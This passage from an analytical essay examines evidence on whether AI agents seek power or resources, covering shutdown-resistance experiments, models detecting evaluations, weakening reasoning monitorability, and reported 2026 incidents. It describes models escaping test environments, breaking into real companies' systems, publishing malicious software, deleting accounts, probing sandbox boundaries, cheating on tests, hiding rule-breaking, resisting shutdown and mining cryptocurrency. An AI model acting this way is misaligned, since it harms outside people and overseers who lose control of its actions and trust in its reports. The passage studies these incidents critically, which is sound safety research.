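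Role-play is harder to rule out. The model reads a file that rates its past cooperation with the other model out of ten, with 9.5 for a trusted colleague and 2.1 for an unreliable one. That could suggest a story about loyalty, which a model trained on human stories might continue. Song's team lists role-play among the possible causes, along with imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real motive to preserve other models. Song told Kahn that the team does not know which is right.

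The cause would matter if an AI controlled people. If it wanted to protect other AI systems, it would have to consider the danger people posed to all of them, which could last long after people stopped being a danger to the AI itself. If it was reluctant to harm anyone it had worked with, that reluctance might extend to the people it controlled. We can't tell from the experiments which motive would be stronger, because no person in them stood to lose their freedom.

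### When the model suspects a test

All these results depend on whether the model believed the situation was real, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did not. Google DeepMind found that Gemini had wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply immediately. Fewer failures remained when Gemini was instructed to comply, but it had wondered this in 89 per cent of them. In such runs, Gemini may have seen getting round the shutdown as the solution to a puzzle.

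Newer models are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of the runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

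A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, and a careful model might do so in real work too. But models can tell tests from real work to some extent. In a study published in November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

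Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. A likely reason is that models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models respected warnings 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick.

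Suspicion could therefore have affected the shutdown experiments in either direction. A model that thought the shutdown message was an obstacle in a puzzle would have resisted more than it would in reality, and one that thought it was a test of obedience would have resisted less. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also says that test awareness can lead developers to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

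A model that finds evidence of an affair in the same inbox as plans for its own shutdown has good reason to suspect that someone staged the scenario. Removing the shutdown plans takes away the threat, but it also makes the inbox more believable. If the model then behaves differently, the reason might be that it faces no threat or that it no longer suspects a staged scenario. A fair comparison would need two versions that models found equally convincing, and the experimenter would have to check this for each new generation of models.

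Most of the rates for blackmail, shutdown resistance and sandbagging come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer models' good scores are harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November 2026. According to the report, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Because tests should become more misleading as models improve, thezvi takes an unchanged score to mean that developers are losing ground.

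It is also becoming harder to find out a model's motives by reading its reasoning, which is how Google DeepMind diagnosed Gemini's confusion. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best in AISI's tests was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also weigh up a shutdown without leaving a record. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

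Researchers can partly make up for this by examining the activity inside a model. Anthropic did so with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which sometimes broke rules during testing and hid it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of concealment even where the model's written explanation looked innocent. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no separate hidden goal. This evidence doesn't rely on the model's own account of its motives, and it supports the second explanation for shutdown resistance, that models resist in order to finish their task.

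### Taking the threat away halfway through

The experiments in this section compare separate runs, some with a threat and some without. A model that never faces a threat may never take control, so its good behaviour can't show whether it would give control back. To find out, an experimenter would have to threaten a model, let it gain some control over its operators, and then remove the threat during the same run.

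For example, a model managing a simulated office might read that its operators plan to replace it, and respond by locking them out of an account they need. Later it would receive convincing news that they had cancelled the plan and could no longer replace it. The experimenter would then check whether it restored their access without being asked. A second group of models would not receive this news, which would show how often models restore access for other reasons.

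If the first group of models gave the account back and the second kept it, the threat would explain why they had kept it. If both groups kept it, the experimenter could repeat the run with an account that was worthless to the model and took no effort to return. A model that still kept it would probably be acting from habit or valuing control for its own sake.

Directly asking the model to restore the operators' access would make the test uninformative, because current models usually follow clear instructions and would probably comply whatever their motives. The experimenter would also need to make the removal of the threat believable. A real company might well cancel a plan to replace a model, but it would be strange for the operators to permanently lose the ability to replace it. A model that noticed this could conclude that it was in a test, or that the operators were trying to get their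 account back.

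## Do AI agents take resources or access when nobody threatens them?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests in which nobody was trying to shut them down or replace them. Whatever they took must therefore have served the task, been useful to them in some wider way, or been taken by mistake. These cases avoid a problem with staged scenarios, where an experimenter has to remove the threat from the text and may change something else in the process.

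### Four break-ins

Anthropic analysed four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden information called the flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions set no limits on where it could look.

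| Model | What stood in its way | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan needed an account on a public software repository | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Tried to enter several unrelated systems and got into one | It recognised a real company and stopped |
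| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag on its practice target | Entered the system of a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its practice target unreachable | Took administrator access to an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |

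In every case, the model met an obstacle and sought whatever might get it past that obstacle. Mythos 5 needed an email account to register with the repository and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for money to buy a number. When it couldn't get the money, it found a free email service instead, and Anthropic's timeline of the run shows no later search for money. An agent seeking money because it is useful for almost anything would have had reason to keep looking.

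Two of the models also took steps that could have helped them return. The research model installed a program to control the outside machine remotely, and the early Opus 4.6 changed a system's settings to make it easier to enter. But both steps also helped with the break-in under way, and none of the models found its flag, so we can't tell from these runs whether a model would have kept its access after finishing the task.

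### Offering a way out

Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with small changes to learn more about the models' motives. In one set of replays, it told the research model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four steps of discovering that its target had gone. At a later point, while it was working out whether the internet it had reached was real, it gave up within ten steps in 40 per cent of replays.

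If the model had wanted access to other people's computers for some wider purpose, permission to stop would not have removed its reason to break in. The early Opus 4.6 took over somebody else's computer during a task it had been trying to quit without being offered the chance. It used a command meant to abandon the task, which failed because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

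These results suggest that the models were under pressure to produce a flag and had little interest in the access itself. They don't show why the models pursued the flag, because a model trying to finish the task and one trying only to avoid a bad mark might both have accepted an exit without penalty.

Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, and it rarely checked whether it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified it as real and treated it as a participant in the exercise. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the model's operators cut it to zero.

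Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic replayed the moment when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the repository was real. The model then acknowledged that the repository might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

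Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder not to touch systems outside the task, but in only 40 per cent when three steps of its own work came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already been going. This tendency built up within a single run, whereas the shield-collecting agents described earlier acquired their habit over billions of training steps. If an AI in control of people had the same weakness, telling it that they had become harmless might have little effect unless somebody kept reminding it.

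### How Anthropic explained them

Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July and attributed them mainly to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. By September it no longer trusted this explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic had shown fresh copies of the model the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

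The September assessment instead attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. It also found weak hints, in activity inside the models, that Mythos 5 had doubts it never wrote down. The conclusion that the models had no other goals therefore rests on incomplete evidence and comes from the company that built them. The research organisation METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

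Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, but one decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, so that the model would earn a reward only by accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found that version much more usable, but Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake. It later trained a copy of the model on a wider set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

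### Smaller cases

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour during tests and the company's own use of Claude. It sorts the cases into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting real forms it should not have submitted, getting data that was behind a fee or an access check, and bypassing a limit on a web tool.

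Most of these cases began with a tool that didn't work or a page that wouldn't open. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used the flaw to complete the calculations. In another case, Mythos 5 obtained a state agency's data without paying for it while helping a company researcher. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form.

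Anthropic calls most of this persistence. Server time and paid data are resources, so an agent with the resource motive might also take them, on a very small scale. But the models sought particular resources for their tasks, and in a few cases they gained nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, while doing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic interpreted this as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. Haiku also submitted another form several times after being told to stop before the last step, because it expected one more confirmation page. Simple error explains both actions better than the resource motive does, since neither would help an agent pursue most goals.

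A Russian news report, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), quotes Anthropic's warning that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives. That includes innocent explanations, such as the one the model gave for the false tip to police.

### How often does it happen?

A handful of incidents is too few to establish a rate, so Anthropic built simulated versions. One was a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Another gave the models ordinary programming jobs that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

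| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the program that ran the tests was meant to draw out bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model also correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. But the programming jobs show that the problem also occurs when nobody has asked the model to hack.

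Newer models also did better when Anthropic put them at the point in the original run where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23 per cent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 per cent and Opus 5 in all of them. But in a similar replay of the research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays each cover a single step and start from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of what the newer models would do on their own.

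Other companies' models behave similarly. AISI found that Mythos Preview tried to cheat on tests 7.8 per cent of the time and OpenAI's Sol 12.6 per cent, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Two earlier OpenAI models most often cheated by attacking a system other than the target.

### Taking things that any goal could use

In the cases so far, the models took what seemed necessary for the next step. The resource motive would be easier to recognise in an agent that gathered generally useful resources without being asked. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a possible example. During training, an agent called ROME diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. No task had called for either action, and the team attributed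 both to side effects of reinforcement learning.

Of the cases here, this one looks most like the behaviour Omohundro predicted, since a chess robot would also have a use for money. But the team's account is brief and doesn't establish whether the agent was seeking money, or why. Hackers commonly use other people's processors to mine cryptocurrency, so a model trained on internet text could have been copying a familiar pattern.

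Simulations let researchers vary how much an agent needs. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents living off resources on a grid. Each agent used energy and died when it ran out. It could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack others. Its instructions did not make survival a goal.

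When energy was plentiful, the agents shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, agents run by the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another version, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

No operator threatened the study's agents, but they could starve. An agent close to starving gained by killing a neighbour, even though the neighbour had done it no harm. The attacks depended on scarcity, and agents shared in worlds with plenty of resources. That is mildly encouraging about an AI that already ran the world's power stations, since it would not be starving. However, an AI that wanted as many digits of pi as possible would never have enough energy, however much it owned. The models may also have recognised that they were in a survival game and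 played it as one.

A more direct measure is InstrumentalEval, a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks give a model chances to do things such as copy itself or avoid shutdown. The paper compares reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which companies train by rewarding success at tasks, with models trained mainly on human feedback. In one task, a model with the goal of making money set about copying itself, although the goal didn't mention copying.

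The scores depend heavily on the prompt. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the same benchmark on Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The model showed instrumental behaviour in about 82 per cent of tasks when the prompt ended with a line encouraging it, and in about 3 per cent when the line discouraged it. As in the shutdown experiments, this sensitivity to wording is evidence against a strong, fixed drive. The result doesn't show what a model does in a long run, where reminders to Mythos 5 lost their effect within a few steps.

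The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested agents in 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes, labeled for harm and power-seeking. Scoring points conflicted somewhat with behaving ethically. However, the games often reward ambition, and the agents were far weaker than those of 2026, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

### Power over people, or going too far in a task?

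In the best-known case of 2026, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking ability when the model got out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some of their edits appeared under the name of one of the site's administrators.

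Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats the agents as people and hides more important issues. The word also suggests rebellion, and there is little sign of that in these cases. No agent tried to decide what people could do, weaken its operators' ability to stop it later, or make anybody depend on it. The wiki case comes closest, since the agents used other people's wiki and posed as its administrator. But they did so to leave messages, and had no apparent need for the administrator to obey them.

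Opus 4.7's attack on a company still affected outsiders. One of the company's users probably lost an account, and others had their records downloaded. The model treated these people much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent treats a region it doesn't care about, as a place that might contain something useful. The main difference is that a sentence telling the model it had no permission could stop it.

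That attack also resembles the failure Taylor warns about, in which a model carries out a harmful step skilfully but misjudges its usefulness. The company had nothing to do with the exercise, so access to its records could not have led to the flag.

### Does instrumental convergence predict any of this?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that instrumental convergence has never been defined clearly enough to make real predictions about the world. Arepo says that even the most favourable reading of the thesis predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, and says these have rarely come true. The essay also criticises using the thesis to interpret the Hugging Face attack, and proposes replacing it with a framework better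 grounded in evidence.

Others had already read the same attack as a confirmation. Astral Codex Ten called it a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers never intended. On this view, training models on coding, hacking and games gives them goals based on success. These might include completing the task in front of them, doing the kinds of things that worked before, and gaining abilities that would make them more successful in general. After METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that events had matched earlier predictions on more levels than even he had expected.

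How long an AI kept control would depend on which of the goals listed by Astral Codex Ten it had. A wish to complete the current task would end with the task. A preference for whatever worked before could persist after it stopped being useful, and a wish for greater ability in general would give an AI a permanent reason to keep resources. Anthropic's replays support the wish to complete the task, along with some tendency to continue what was already started. Only the cryptocurrency case might be evidence of a more general goal, and it has other explanations.

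On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot. A reader suggested a simpler explanation of the agents' motives, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator could all help it do so. This is still instrumental convergence in its most modest form, because an agent with an ordinary task finds that deception and extra access would help. The record supports one of the claims Thorstad distinguishes, that agents will sometimes pursue such means, but not the stronger claim that they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

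Arepo's complaint about prediction is stronger when we compare models. Access to systems outside the sandbox was equally useful to every model in Anthropic's programming jobs, but Mythos 5 tried to get it in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight released models tested did. A defender of the thesis can answer that it concerns what would help an agent reach its goals, and that training can add other goals, such as staying within limits. That is fair, but it means that forecasting which of these models would break out required knowing how Anthropic had trained them.
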